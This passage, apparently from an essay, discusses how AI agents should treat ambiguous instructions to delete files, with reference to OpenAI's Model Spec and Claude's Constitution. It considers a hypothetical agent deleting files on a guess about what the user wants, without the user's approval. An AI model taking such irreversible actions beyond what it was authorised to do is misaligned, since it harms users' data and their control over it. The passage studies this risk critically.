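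The new version also limits how far an agent can act on a guess about what the user wants. Under a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the model may think about what the user would want on reflection, but it shouldn't treat its prediction "as a decision the user has already made". The passage is mainly about people who may regret a choice, such as sending an angry email, but it applies equally well to the remainder of a batch. The exception reading may be an excellent prediction of what the user will say about files 1, 3, 5 and 6, but the user hasn't said it yet, so the agent shouldn't delete those four files just because the user seems to want a tidy folder.

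Under the new text, as Mowshowitz summarizes it, a model that gets an ambiguous request should cover every possibility if it can, and ask for clarification or offer something safer where needed. Covering every possibility works well for a written answer, which can address two meanings in two paragraphs. But an agent can't both delete file 3 and keep it, so for deletions it can only ask or offer something safer.

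In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks Claude to be exceptionally helpful while avoiding actions that are unsafe, unethical or deceptive. A needless question makes Claude less helpful and a wrong deletion makes it less safe, so this aim doesn't tell an agent how sure it has to be before acting. The paragraph that Milco found is closer to a working rule because it separates reversible actions from destructive ones. The calculation supports that distinction, but it also shows that some reversible actions aren't worth taking on a guess.

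This guidance describes how the companies want their models to behave. Constantin notes that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, so a developer can't rely on the guidance alone to protect file 3.

Users can also change some of the rules. Mowshowitz points out that the 2026 version moves the section on controlling side effects from the root level, which nobody outside OpenAI can override, to the user level, which a user can override with an explicit instruction. A user who is tired of questions can tell the agent to delete whatever they don't name. That instruction would make "no, keep: 2, 4" a clear approval of four deletions, and the user would have chosen the risk.
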